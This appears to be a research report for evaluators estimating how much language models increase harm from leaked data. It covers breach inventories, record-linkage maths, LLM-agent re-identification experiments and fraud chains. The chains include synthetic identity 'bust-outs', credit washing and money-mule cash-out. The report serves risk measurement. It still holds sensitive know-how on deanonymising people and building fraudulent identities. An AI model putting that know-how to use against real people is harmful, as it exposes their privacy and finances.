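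In *Password reuse is rampant*, Radwan and Zejnilovic of Cloudflare report that 41% of successful human logins on websites the company protects used a leaked password between September and November 2024. Cloudflare checked only whether the password had leaked, not whether it had leaked with that person's username. Anyone using "123456" would therefore count, and Thomas and colleagues found that password in 6.4 million credentials. Someone who logs in every day also counts many more times than someone who logs in once a year. The 41% shows how common weak and reused passwords are, but it would greatly overstate the share of leaked credentials that still work.

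Some data becomes more usable before it decays. Websites usually store passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that an attacker has to crack by guessing. *Multi-Factor Credential Hashing for Asymmetric Brute-Force Attack Resistance* (2023) analyses an online community that cracks hashes from thousands of breaches. In the average breach, the community had cracked 57% of the hashes within a month. An inventory taken on the day of a leak could therefore miss that criminals will soon be able to read more than half of the passwords.

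Another common error is to treat old data as fresh because it has just appeared. In *Inside the Synthient Threat Data*, Hunt checks for this by comparing a sample of about 94,000 email addresses with those in his service, which already contained 92% of them. It also contained 91% of the full set of 183 million addresses from stealer logs, leaving 16.4 million that were new to it. Even data that is new to the service may be old, since at least one of the decade-old passwords that Hunt's subscribers recognised had never appeared there before.

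### Who can get the data

Data that anyone can download matters more for uplift than data held by one skilled group, which may have been able to exploit it without AI. The inventory should therefore record whether each leak is public, shared in private forums, for sale, or apparently still held only by the thief.

Thomas and colleagues found 123 million credentials in 3,527 public documents, but 1.8 billion in 258 leaks from private forums. Someone who looked only at public sources would have found about 6% of the total. The researchers designed their collection around the idea that leaks sold privately eventually appear for free. That happened with the National Public Data files, which a seller offered for $3.5 million in April 2024. Hunt received a copy in June, and someone posted the data publicly in August.

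Data on sale in April may be free by the end of the summer, so an evaluator should date each inventory entry and keep it up to date. An evaluator who overlooks the change from private to public might attribute the resulting harm to a new AI model.

### From 500 million rows to 20 million people

In a hypothetical leak, a seller advertises 500 million rows. Removing duplicates leaves 200 million, which describe 80 million people at an average of 2.5 rows each. For 20 million of these people, the data includes lasting identifiers such as a birth date or an identity number. The advertised row count is therefore 25 times the number of people whose exposure is hard to undo.

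The other 60 million people have only an email address and a password exposed. If 6.9% of the passwords still open the person's email account, about 4.1 million people are at risk of having that account broken into. The evaluator should keep this figure separate from the 20 million, because it will shrink as people change their passwords.

Both numbers need ranges. If the true number of people is 60 to 100 million, and 20% to 30% of them have lasting identifiers in the data, the second group could be 12 to 30 million. The evaluator also has to compare the leak with older ones. If older leaks already exposed the same identifiers for 12 million of the 20 million people, this leak adds only 8 million people to the stockpile. A fraudster who has no other data can still use the identifiers of all 20 million.

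Some of the 20 million may already be victims and should be subtracted from the latent stockpile, but there is little evidence on how many. In the Chicago study, about 11,500 people had vulnerable accounts. Over eight years, the university recorded suspicious activity on 984 accounts during the six worst days, and on 10 to 100 accounts on each of 23 other days. Those days account for at most about 28% of the vulnerable accounts, but quieter days and unnoticed abuse would add to the total.

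### Files that have no rows

The steps so far work for tables, but not for the loose files that extortion groups publish. Ignoring those files is a serious error when measuring AI uplift, because only a language model can read them with little effort.

In 2025, Lab 1 published an analysis of 141,168,340 files from 1,297 breaches and ransomware incidents. Lab 1 found human resources data in 82% of the incidents, U.S. Social Security numbers in 51% and bank statements in 49%. Financial documents made up 41% of the files. BenefitsPRO, a trade publication, reports that 58% of the incidents involved recruitment data, which can include names and addresses from CVs.

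Lab 1 sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits if companies worry about such files. The percentages are shares of incidents, so an incident with one Social Security number counts the same as one with a million. All of the data was already public, so the sample may over-represent companies that refused to pay a ransom. The study is good evidence that sensitive documents are common in leaks, but it can't show how many people they describe.

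Estimating how many people each leak affects would require a random sample of its files. Suppose a leak has 100,000 files, and 20 of a random 1,000 contain identity numbers, with an average of three people's numbers in each. The whole leak would contain about 6,000 mentions of identity numbers. The number of people would be lower, because the same employee may appear in a contract, a payslip and a tax form.

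### Counting without holding stolen records

Copying a breach corpus may be illegal, depending on the country, and someone could steal the new copy. An evaluator can learn a lot from metadata without copying the corpus. For example, Have I Been Pwned's *National Public Data* (2024) gives the date of the breach, the date the service added it, the number of accounts and a description of the contents. An evaluator can use such entries to sort leaks by age and by what they exposed.

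Adding up the accounts in each breach overcounts the people affected. In November 2026, Have I Been Pwned's *Check if your email address has been exposed in a data breach* showed a total of 17.9 billion addresses from 1,054 websites. That is more than twice the world's population, because the service counts an address once for each breach it appears in.

Overlap rates help the evaluator estimate how much of a leak is new. In *1000 Data Breaches Later the Disclosure Lag Is Worse Than Ever*, Hunt (2026) mentions that his service already had 85% of the 7.5 million email addresses leaked from the cruise operator Carnival, so only about 1.1 million were new. But the leak also included birth dates, which may have been new even for people whose addresses were not, so the evaluator shouldn't discount birth dates and other lasting attributes by 85%.

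The service also organises its data by email address, so it leaves out records that don't have one. The National Public Data files with Social Security numbers contained no email addresses. The 134 million accounts in the service's entry for that breach come from other files that people attributed to the same company. Hunt also received 70 million rows from a US criminal-records database but didn't load them, because they had no email addresses either. An inventory based only on this service would miss some of the longest-lasting data in circulation.

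Public statistics cover some leaks that the service lacks. The *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) from the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, counted a record 3,322 data compromises. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breaches Hit Record High but Victim Numbers Decline* puts the number of victims at 279 million in 2025, down from 1.4 billion in 2024. The Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports more than 471 million victim notices in the first half of 2026.

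These figures total about 2.15 billion, or roughly six for every American, so they count many people several times. The center also counts leaks of previously stolen data as compromises. Other leaks may be missing or be reported late. According to Insurance Journal's *ITRC* (2026), only 30% of companies gave details of their breaches in 2025. Carnival told its customers 43 days after learning of its breach, and Hunt points out that some companies never have to tell customers about a breach.

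When a count requires the records themselves, the evaluator can ask an organisation that already holds them lawfully to do it. A breached company, for instance, has the original files. Notification services can also do some of this counting. Hunt found that 2.9 million of his 5.9 million subscribers were in the compilation of two billion addresses, although people who sign up for such a service may not be typical.

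The Chicago study used a similar division of labour to protect the university's own records. The researchers sent their guesses to the security team, which checked them against the password history and returned the results without names. The researchers still worked with breached data. An evaluator who wants to avoid that would have to leave both sides of the comparison to the organisations that hold the data, and would receive only totals, such as the number of distinct people with each attribute exposed, by year of leak.

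## Measuring how well records can be joined, with and without language models

An inventory shows how many people's details have leaked, but one person's details are often scattered over several leaks. To combine a person's birth date, address and employer, a fraudster has to work out which records describe that person. Statisticians automated much of this work more than fifty years ago, so the baseline for measuring a language model's uplift is already strong, at least for data in tidy columns.

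### The Fellegi–Sunter model

Most conventional record linkage is based on a model that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. National statistical agencies use it, according to *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023). The method compares two records field by field and uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees when the records describe different people. *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages* (2019) explains that analysts can estimate both from an already linked file by counting how often the field agrees among matched pairs and among unmatched pairs.

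A field that agrees gets a weight of log2(m/u). A field that disagrees gets log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative, and a missing field usually counts as zero. The weights add up to a score, and each extra point doubles the odds that the two records match. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
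| Surname | 0.90 | 0.01 | 6.49 | −3.31 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 13.21 | −4.32 |
| Postcode | 0.60 | 0.001 | 9.23 | −1.32 |

Suppose two leaks each list a million people, and 500,000 people are in both. There are a trillion possible pairs of records, so the odds against a random pair being a match are about 2 million to 1. A pair needs a score of about 20.9 to bring those odds to even. A pair that agrees on all three fields scores 28.9, which makes the odds about 256 to 1 in favour. A pair that agrees on surname and birth date but not postcode scores 18.4, which means there is only a 15% chance that both records describe the same person.

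Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to review. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) recounts their proof that this rule leaves as few pairs undecided as possible for any chosen error rates. In the example, an analyst who wants to be 95% sure of a match before linking a pair, and to reject any pair with less than a 1% chance of matching, would set the thresholds at 25.2 and 14.3. The pair with different postcodes would go to the reviewer, who might notice the same unusual employer in both records. A language model could do much of this reviewing.

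The model's main weakness is its assumption, set out in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), that fields agree or disagree independently. A mother and daughter who live together may share a surname and a postcode, so adding both weights overstates the chance that their records belong to one person. The weights also need to reflect how common each value is. If the surname in the 15% pair belonged to one person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the chance of a match would rise to about 94%.

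Programs avoid comparing a trillion pairs by first using a step called blocking, which selects only pairs that have something in common, such as part of a name or a telephone number. If blocking leaves out a true match, the next step can't recover it. An evaluator who gives the model a better shortlist of pairs than the conventional tool gets will therefore credit the model with matches that are due to the shortlist.

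### How few details single someone out

In 2000 Latanya Sweeney calculated that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender was unique for about 87% of Americans, a figure that Lermen and colleagues and many others still cite. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got about 63%. The result depends heavily on how many people share a ZIP code. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,000 combinations. If people were spread evenly over them, about 84% would be unique in a ZIP code of 10,000 people and about 60% in one of 30,000.

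Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that people's tastes can identify them too. Netflix had released film ratings without names for a programming contest, and the two researchers matched some of the records to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Their method gives more weight to rarely rated films, for the same reason that a rare surname deserves more weight than a common one. It accepts the best match only if it scores well above the second best.

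Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* that four points would still single out 93% of 60 million people, although critics had argued that such results hold only for small datasets. They could prove a lower bound of only 22% with four points, but 87% with five.

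All these percentages except the Netflix result measure uniqueness. To identify a unique person, an attacker still needs a second file that contains the person's name along with the same details, recorded correctly. A search that relied on Hunt's real birth date would have failed in the National Public Data files, where he found two wrong birth dates for himself.

### Language models on structured records

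One of the clearest comparisons between conventional tools and language models uses sanctions lists. The same person often appears on several countries' lists under different spellings, and OpenSanctions, which merges the lists, employs analysts to decide which entries match. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of entries from 293 sources and used samples of them to compare OpenSanctions' own matching program with language models that had no special training for the task.

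| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B (open) | 96.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% |

The F1 scores understate the difference between the conventional program and GPT-4o. About 77% of the pairs were true matches, so a program that always answered "match" would get an F1 score of 87%. The conventional program wrongly linked about 62% of the pairs that did not match, and GPT-4o about 4%. If only 10% of the pairs had been true matches, the same error rates would have given the conventional program a precision of about 15% and GPT-4o about 74%.

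The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conventional program, though. Analysts check OpenSanctions' results, so it set the program's threshold low to miss almost no matches. A fraudster with no analysts would set it higher, missing more matches but making fewer wrong ones. An evaluator should compare the two tools over a range of thresholds, or at least at the same recall. A higher threshold would not fix every error. The program gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to a pair of men on a Pakistani list who had the same name but different identity numbers and fathers.

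The language models also often missed matches between names in different scripts, such as Latin and Arabic, and sometimes treated a trivial difference, such as a date one day out, as proof that two entries described different people. The prompt may partly explain the second mistake, because it told the models to look for conflicts. The models were also slow. Llama took about 25 seconds per pair, so checking a million pairs one after another would take more than nine months.

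*Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) describes a faster design, in which a language model turns each record into a list of numbers once and reuses that list in every comparison. In another design, the model reads both records together. Some models of these kinds are small and older than today's chatbots, so an evaluator has to state whether they belong to the baseline or to the AI side of the uplift measurement.

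Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents. They drew 1,000 users from the Netflix data and copied between two and eight ratings from each. They then changed about half of the copied ratings by one star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The task was to match each altered copy to its user among the 1,000.

| Ratings available | Conventional method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
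|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With six or eight ratings, a model could add very little. With two ratings, GPT-5 found about 20 percentage points more of the users than the conventional method, while Claude 4.5 did slightly worse and its results varied a lot between samples.

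The uplift also depends on who the attacker is. Experts designed the conventional method and the researchers chose its settings, whereas the agents had only general instructions in plain language and the ability to run code. GPT-5's uplift in accuracy is close to zero for an expert with eight ratings, but close to 99 percentage points for someone who could not have programmed the attack.

### Inferring details from text

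Emails, posts and chat messages have no columns to compare, so someone first has to turn them into something like fields. Many useful details, such as a person's income or home city, may only be implied, and deducing them from the text is called attribute inference. Mireshghallah and Li distinguish this from attribute aggregation, which means collecting details that are stated outright but scattered.

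Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, in which four AI agents extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Fellegi–Sunter weights show how much such guesses help match records. Suppose 1% of the people in a leak live in a given city. If a record states the city with 98% accuracy, agreement adds 6.6 points to the match score and disagreement subtracts 5.6. If a model infers the city with 85% accuracy, agreement adds 6.4 points but disagreement subtracts only 2.7. The inferred city is almost as useful for finding candidates but much less useful for ruling them out.

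A model that infers the wrong employer for someone may also get their city and salary wrong for the same reason, and a program that treats these as three independent pieces of evidence will assign too much confidence to the result. An evaluator should therefore measure how often errors occur together, as well as the accuracy for each attribute. The baseline should include a keyword search and a guess of the most common value, since a model that labels everyone on a mostly male forum as male will look accurate.

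### Linking people through what they write

Lermen and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests on free text. They first needed accounts whose true matches were known, which anonymous posters do not reveal. They found users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They then used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. They also split individual Reddit users' histories into two artificial accounts, either by topic or by date.

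In one experiment, an AI agent tried to identify 338 of the Hacker News users by searching the web, using summaries of their posts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Its recall was therefore 67% and its precision 90%, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The agent identified a smaller share of two small groups from Reddit. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their software careers, with 90% precision. The researchers write that the agent did in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but no investigator attempted the same profiles.

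The model's contribution to such a result is hard to distinguish from the search engine's, so the researchers also built a system with four separate stages. In the extract stage, a model summarises what a person's posts reveal about them. In the search stage, the system converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and shortlists the closest candidates. In the reason stage, stronger models compare the shortlisted people and pick one or none. In the calibrate stage, the system rates its confidence in each match and discards matches that fall below a cutoff.

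The researchers used this system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (adapted from the Netflix attack) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning added | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method compared 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, but a language model had to supply them for the Hacker News profiles. The method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the profiles but provided no way to tell which matches were correct. This shows that the Netflix method works badly on such data, but it doesn't show how well the best alternative without AI would work. A skilled person might, for example, search the forum for a rare combination of employer and home town, which the researchers did not test. The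 difference between 45.1% and 0.1% therefore probably overstates the uplift for a skilled attacker.

A few more high-confidence errors would also change the 45.1% a lot, because it represents about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones. In the researchers' separate test of pool size, recall at 99% precision was 33.0% with the full pool.

Recall fell as the pool grew, because more people resembled the right one. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Each tenfold increase lowered recall by about nine percentage points, and extending that trend gives about 45% for a million candidates. *Expanding the attack surface* reports a similarly slow decline for an attack on location and grocery shopping data. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a model for making such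 forecasts from small experiments. The University of Oxford's *Pioneering new mathematical model could help protect privacy* (2025) says the model could help explain why some techniques do well in small studies but misidentify people in real use.

Results were much weaker on Reddit's film forums. The researchers took 9,781 people who had posted in both the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, and tried to match each person's two sets of posts using only their opinions of films. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. Nearly half of these people had only one film in common between the two sets, and for them recall at 90% precision was 3.1%. For the 241 people with ten or more films in common, it was 48.1%.

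Splitting Reddit histories by date, with a year's gap between the halves, gave much better results, presumably because hundreds of comments reveal far more than a few film reviews. With 5,000 people to find among 10,000 candidates, recall was 67.3% at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. The classical method, which compared only the forums people had used, had recall of 0.4% and 0.2% at the same precision levels.

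The researchers acknowledge that their subjects were probably easier to find than most people. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn may never have cared about anonymity, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps apart. When a reader of Lermen and colleagues' online summary made the same objection, the researchers replied that this bias inflates recall but not the rate of wrong guesses, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile. Even if they are right, precision can fall sharply when many people have no match.

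### When most people have no match

In the results so far, every person had a match to find, but leaks often overlap much less. If only 10% of a gym's members are also patients at a particular clinic, a correct search of the clinic's files should return no match for nine out of ten members.

At 54.2% recall and 90% precision, a system attempting to match 100 people who all have a match produces about 54 correct matches and 6 wrong ones. If only 100 people out of 1,000 have a match, and the system also names a wrong person for 6% of the other 900, that adds 54 more errors. Only 54 of the 114 matches are then correct, so precision falls from 90% to about 47%. If one person in 100 had a match, precision would be about 8%.

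The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same for people without a match. It could be lower, because no candidate fits them well, or higher, because the right candidate is not there to beat a near miss. Lermen and colleagues measured it with 5,000 of the date-split Reddit accounts that had a match and 5,000 that did not. They calculate precision as:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

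π is the share of people who have a match. Among those people, T is the share the system matches correctly, and F is the share it matches to the wrong person. Among people without a match, N is the share the system matches to someone anyway. Setting π to 0.1, T to 0.542 and both F and N to 0.06 gives the 47% above.

The 47% comes from leaving the confidence cutoff unchanged. Lermen and colleagues instead raise the cutoff as matches become rarer, which keeps precision at 90% but lowers recall. They could not include the fourth stage in this test. Without it, recall was about 48% when everyone had a match, and they report that it never fell below 9%, even when only one person in 10,000 had one.

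Their sample is too small to establish that last figure. To keep 90% precision with so few matches, the system could name a wrong person for at most about one in a million people without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such people, and a single error among them would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. The 9% must therefore come from a cutoff at which the system made no such errors. But zero errors in 5,000 attempts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as 6 in 10,000, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. At that error rate, the test supports 9% recall at 90% precision only if at least 6% of people have a match.

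An evaluator should include many people without a match and calculate in advance how many the test needs. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million attempts without an error. The evaluator can roughly estimate π from the inventory, for instance from the share of email addresses that two leaks have in common. The estimate should be a range, because misusers can choose which leaks to combine, and two leaks from shops in the same town will overlap far more than two picked at random.

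### How the choice of people changes the result

Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Several groups have tried to identify the interviewees, and their success rates depend heavily on which interviewees they count. Lermen and colleagues' agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct. Those 9 are 27% of the 33 scientists, but only 7% of the 125 scientists interviewed.

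Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to match all 1,250 interviews and, for 43 of them (3.4%), found matches that passed their checks. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) used an earlier attack on the same interviews and kept 53 (4.2%) with evidence that people could verify. These figures are uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities.

The checks made a large difference. On the first pass, Wen and Li's system returned confident matches for 124 interviews, but 60 of these were just Anthropic's published dataset, and 61 named an individual. The researchers repeated the search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times.

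Ko and colleagues selected even more narrowly. They gave an agent 40 of the anonymous search histories AOL released in 2006, chosen because the users kept mentioning the same places, jobs or niche interests. The researchers could confirm the agent's answer for 10 of them. The 40 were chosen from about 1.6 million histories, so the 25% rate is very weak evidence about the average user.

Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves in a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about themselves. The five best set-ups, two of which used open models, named 47% to 48% of these people. When the models expressed high confidence, the six strongest set-ups were correct 89% to 97% of the time. Averaged over all the set-ups, the models named 51% of professors correctly with high confidence, but only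 6% of actors.

Part of this success came from what the models had learned in training, since three open models named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web. That knowledge would rarely help with leaked data, because most people in a customer database are not public figures. But once the right person appeared in the search results, the models named them 91% of the time, which suggests that the hard part was finding the candidate. That part may be easier for someone who holds a breach corpus, because the candidates are already in a file.

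### What carries over to breach data

None of these experiments used breach data, so an evaluator has to judge which results would apply to it. The safest conclusion is that language models add little when records share a reliable identifier. In the earlier example, the pair that agreed on surname and birth date but not postcode had a 15% chance of being a match. Suppose both records also contain the same email address, with m at 0.5 and u at one in 10 million for that field. The odds of a match rise to more than 800,000 to 1 in favour, and ordinary software can compare the addresses with very little computation.

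Models should help more when such identifiers are missing, and the evidence mostly supports this. GPT-5's advantage on the Netflix data was largest when only two ratings were available. Gains should be largest for free text, though the weak classical baseline makes their size hard to estimate. A model still needs enough text, so the film forum results may be a better guide to short customer-service messages in a leak than the results for Reddit users with hundreds of comments.

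The evidence is weaker for mixed languages, where models might be especially useful. Names in different scripts were one of the models' main sources of error on the sanctions data, and fewer than 4% of those pairs matched a name in Latin script with one in another script. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), a benchmark based on real chatbot conversations, treats non-English data as too rare to use and notes that the language alone could identify a user. But in a leak from a Brazilian shop, nearly everyone would write in Portuguese, so the language would identify nobody. An evaluator would need to test each combination of languages and scripts that is common in the leaks.

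Errors in the data are another difference. Wen and Li replaced identifying details with plausible false ones in 143 of their invented interviews, each of which at least one model had solved. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription mistakes and still named the right person. That tolerance would help with a badly typed customer record, but it could also lead a model to merge the records of two people with the same name. A test on breach data should therefore include both wrong details about the right person and correct details about a similar person.

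The mix of records matters as much as the model's score on any one kind. Suppose two leaks have a million people in common. For 600,000 of them, the records share an email address, and both a conventional matching tool and a language model find them all. Another 300,000 have only names and partial details, and the conventional tool finds 80% of them while the model finds 90%. The last 100,000 appear only in free text in one of the leaks, where the conventional tool finds 1% and the model finds 45%. In total, the conventional tool finds 841,000 people and the model finds 915,000. An evaluator who tested only free text would report that the model finds 45 times as many people, although it finds only 9% more across both leaks.

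## From a joined record to harm: fraud, extortion and exposure

A fraudster who has assembled a detailed profile of a stranger must still get past a bank's identity checks, obtain money and move it where the bank cannot recover it. Most harms involve a series of stages like this, and one stage usually limits how often they all succeed, so making any other stage faster changes little.

### Finding the stage that limits a harm

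Suppose a group of fraudsters can prepare 10,000 profiles a month but withdraw money from only 50 accounts. Better analysis could raise the group's income without adding victims, by helping it choose which 50 accounts to empty. If the group used to pick accounts holding $2,000 each, and a model helps it find 50 that hold $8,000 each, its income rises from $100,000 to $400,000. A limit of $3,000 per withdrawal would hold the new total to $150,000. An evaluator who counted only victims would miss the gain with or without the limit.

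Evaluators can rarely watch a criminal group at work, but they can look for outside signs of which stage limits it. Unused material piles up before that stage, and the people who control it can demand most of the proceeds. A very large breach is also a rough natural experiment, because it suddenly adds data without changing the later stages. If the number of victims barely rises afterwards, data was probably not the limit.

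### How an invented person gets a credit history

Synthetic identity fraud uses an invented person built partly from real people's data, whereas in ordinary identity theft a criminal poses as one real person. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) gives the example of combining a man's driving licence number, a woman's bank account number and a child's Social Security number. Because the fraudster mixes people's data on purpose, skill at linking one person's records matters less here than in most uses of leaked data.

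American lenders check applicants with a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. An invented person has no record at first, but applying for credit creates one, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed White Paper Examines Synthetic ID Fraud* (2019). The fraudster then keeps applying until a lender approves an application.

In the interview *Synthetic identity fraud*, Boston Fed payments fraud expert Mike Timoney calls the first credit card issued to a synthetic identity a "proof of life". The fraudster uses the card and repays it like a good customer, so the credit rating rises and the bank raises the limit. Eventually the fraudster spends the full limit, perhaps $25,000, and disappears. Bankers call this a "bust-out".

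The fraud works best with a Social Security number whose real owner is not using it. American children usually receive a number at birth but have little use for it until they are nearly adults, so Timoney says misuse may go unnoticed for 14 or 15 years. Many elderly people no longer apply for loans, and their numbers may come with an excellent credit rating. Prisoners are also unlikely to notice misuse. An inventory of leaked data should therefore count these groups' identity numbers separately.

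A fraudster can build credit histories for a thousand invented people at the same time, so the limit may be the labour of maintaining them. Software can do that labour, though a language model cannot shorten two years of repayments. TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* says that AI has removed the need for research, patience and manual upkeep, but gives no figures for the labour saved. TransUnion is a credit bureau that sells fraud detection.

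An identity may remain useful for fraud even after a default. In "credit washing", someone falsely claims to be a victim of identity theft so that a credit bureau removes a bad debt from the credit file. TransUnion reports that removals of written-off debts at the consumer's request grew 595% between January 2024 and June 2026, and says they are closely correlated with credit washing. Genuine victims request such removals too. But among accounts opened after a removal, lenders wrote off 12.5% at an early stage, against 3.7% of comparable accounts.

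### Why the losses are hard to count

When an invented borrower disappears, there is often nobody to report a crime. TransUnion notes that lenders often record the loss as bad debt, as if an honest customer had failed to pay. PaymentsJournal, discussing a Federal Reserve paper, mentions data suggesting that credit losses may be overstated by 20%. Recording fraud as bad debt would inflate them. Lenders may never have suspected the applicant. ABA Banking Journal (2019) cites an estimate that traditional fraud models fail to flag 85% to 95% of the applicants identified as synthetic.

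Lenders have also used different definitions of synthetic identity fraud, so in 2021 the Federal Reserve announced a common one that a group of fraud experts had developed. It covers combining personal details to fabricate a person or entity for dishonest gain.

Published loss figures for synthetic identity fraud come from sources with different methods and interests. Digital Transactions' *How IDs Invented out of Whole Cloth Have Become a Fast-Growing Scourge* covers the Federal Reserve's first paper on this fraud, and the Federal Reserve released a later estimate with its guidance for banks. The Boston Fed's figure for 2023 comes from FiVerity, an anti-fraud company. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* covers a study by Datos Insights and Mitek Systems, which sells identity checks. TransUnion estimates exposure, which is what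 lenders stand to lose on open accounts. Digital Transactions' *The Threat From Synthetic Identity Fraud Remains Potent, TransUnion Finds* gives one of its earlier figures.

| Period | US estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6 billion | Lenders' losses | Digital Transactions |
| 2020 | $20 billion | Financial institutions' losses | Federal Reserve |
| 2020 | $1.8 billion | Unsecured credit losses | Biometric Update |
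| 2023 | Over $35 billion | All losses | Boston Fed |
| Mid-2024 | $3.2 billion | Lenders' exposure | Digital Transactions |
| End of 2024 | $3.3 billion | Lenders' exposure | TransUnion |
| 2025 | $2.94 billion | Unsecured credit losses | Biometric Update |
| Mid-2026 | $2.4 billion | Lenders' exposure | TransUnion |

The higher estimate for 2020 is 11 times the lower one. Timoney gives a third figure for that year, about $8 billion, and describes growth since then to more than $30 billion. Some of that growth may come from switching between sources. An evaluator should compare only figures from the same series.

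Even then, the direction is unclear. Unsecured credit losses rose 63% between 2020 and 2025, but lenders' exposure fell by a quarter between mid-2024 and mid-2026, when AI tools were improving quickly. The fall is only weak evidence against a large AI-driven rise in this kind of borrowing, because TransUnion does not explain it, and its *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) warns that the estimates reflect only the credit categories it measured. Timoney says that fraudsters have moved towards opening bank accounts, which would not show up as exposure on loans and cards.

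### The case that cash-out is the limit

If criminals already have more data than they can use, making it easier to analyze will add little harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, make this argument about account takeover, in which a criminal logs in to someone else's existing account, in this case an American consumer's bank account.

They start from the fact that US rules limit consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund everything. If anyone with a password could send money untraceably and irreversibly, dishonest customers could send money to themselves, claim that a thief had done it and collect a refund. Banks could not afford refunds on those terms, so they must be able to reverse or trace most transfers that need only a password.

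Thieves get around this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and send it on. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief transfers $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. The bank then discovers the fraud, takes back the $9,000 and refunds the victim. The mule is left owing $8,100, the same amount the thief gained. Most mules make only one transfer, so the thief constantly needs new ones.

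Passwords were much easier to get. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Florêncio and Herley also quote a Cisco estimate of up to 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. Sellers offered account details for 5% of the balance or less, which implies that whoever could empty the account kept at least 95% of the value.

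The price evidence is the weakest part of Florêncio and Herley's argument. As they point out, these were asking prices in markets full of cheats, and nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. Their argument also leaves out email and social media accounts, and small businesses, whose losses the refund rules do not cover. But it is persuasive for stolen bank passwords, the case they chose. A model that sorts these passwords faster would help thieves choose richer accounts, but otherwise it would mostly increase the number of accounts waiting for money mules.

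### Tracing fraud back to a breach

In *Personal Information* (2007), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined the 24 largest breaches reported in the news media between January 2000 and June 2005 to see whether they had led to identity theft. Three appeared to have led to fraud on existing accounts and one to new accounts opened in victims' names. GAO found no clear evidence of identity theft from 18 others and had too little information on the remaining two.

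This is weaker support than it appears for the view that most leaked data does no harm, because the sample included many breaches in which nobody may have wanted the data. Nine of the 18 involved stolen computer equipment or lost backup tapes. Among the 13 breaches that involved hacking or deception, four led to known fraud and two were unclear.

Fraud is also hard to trace. In about 65% of the identity theft complaints that the Federal Trade Commission received over eleven months, the victim did not know or did not report how the criminal got the information. Investigators told GAO that thieves sometimes hold data for a year or more before using it. Some companies said they knew of no fraud but admitted they could not be sure.

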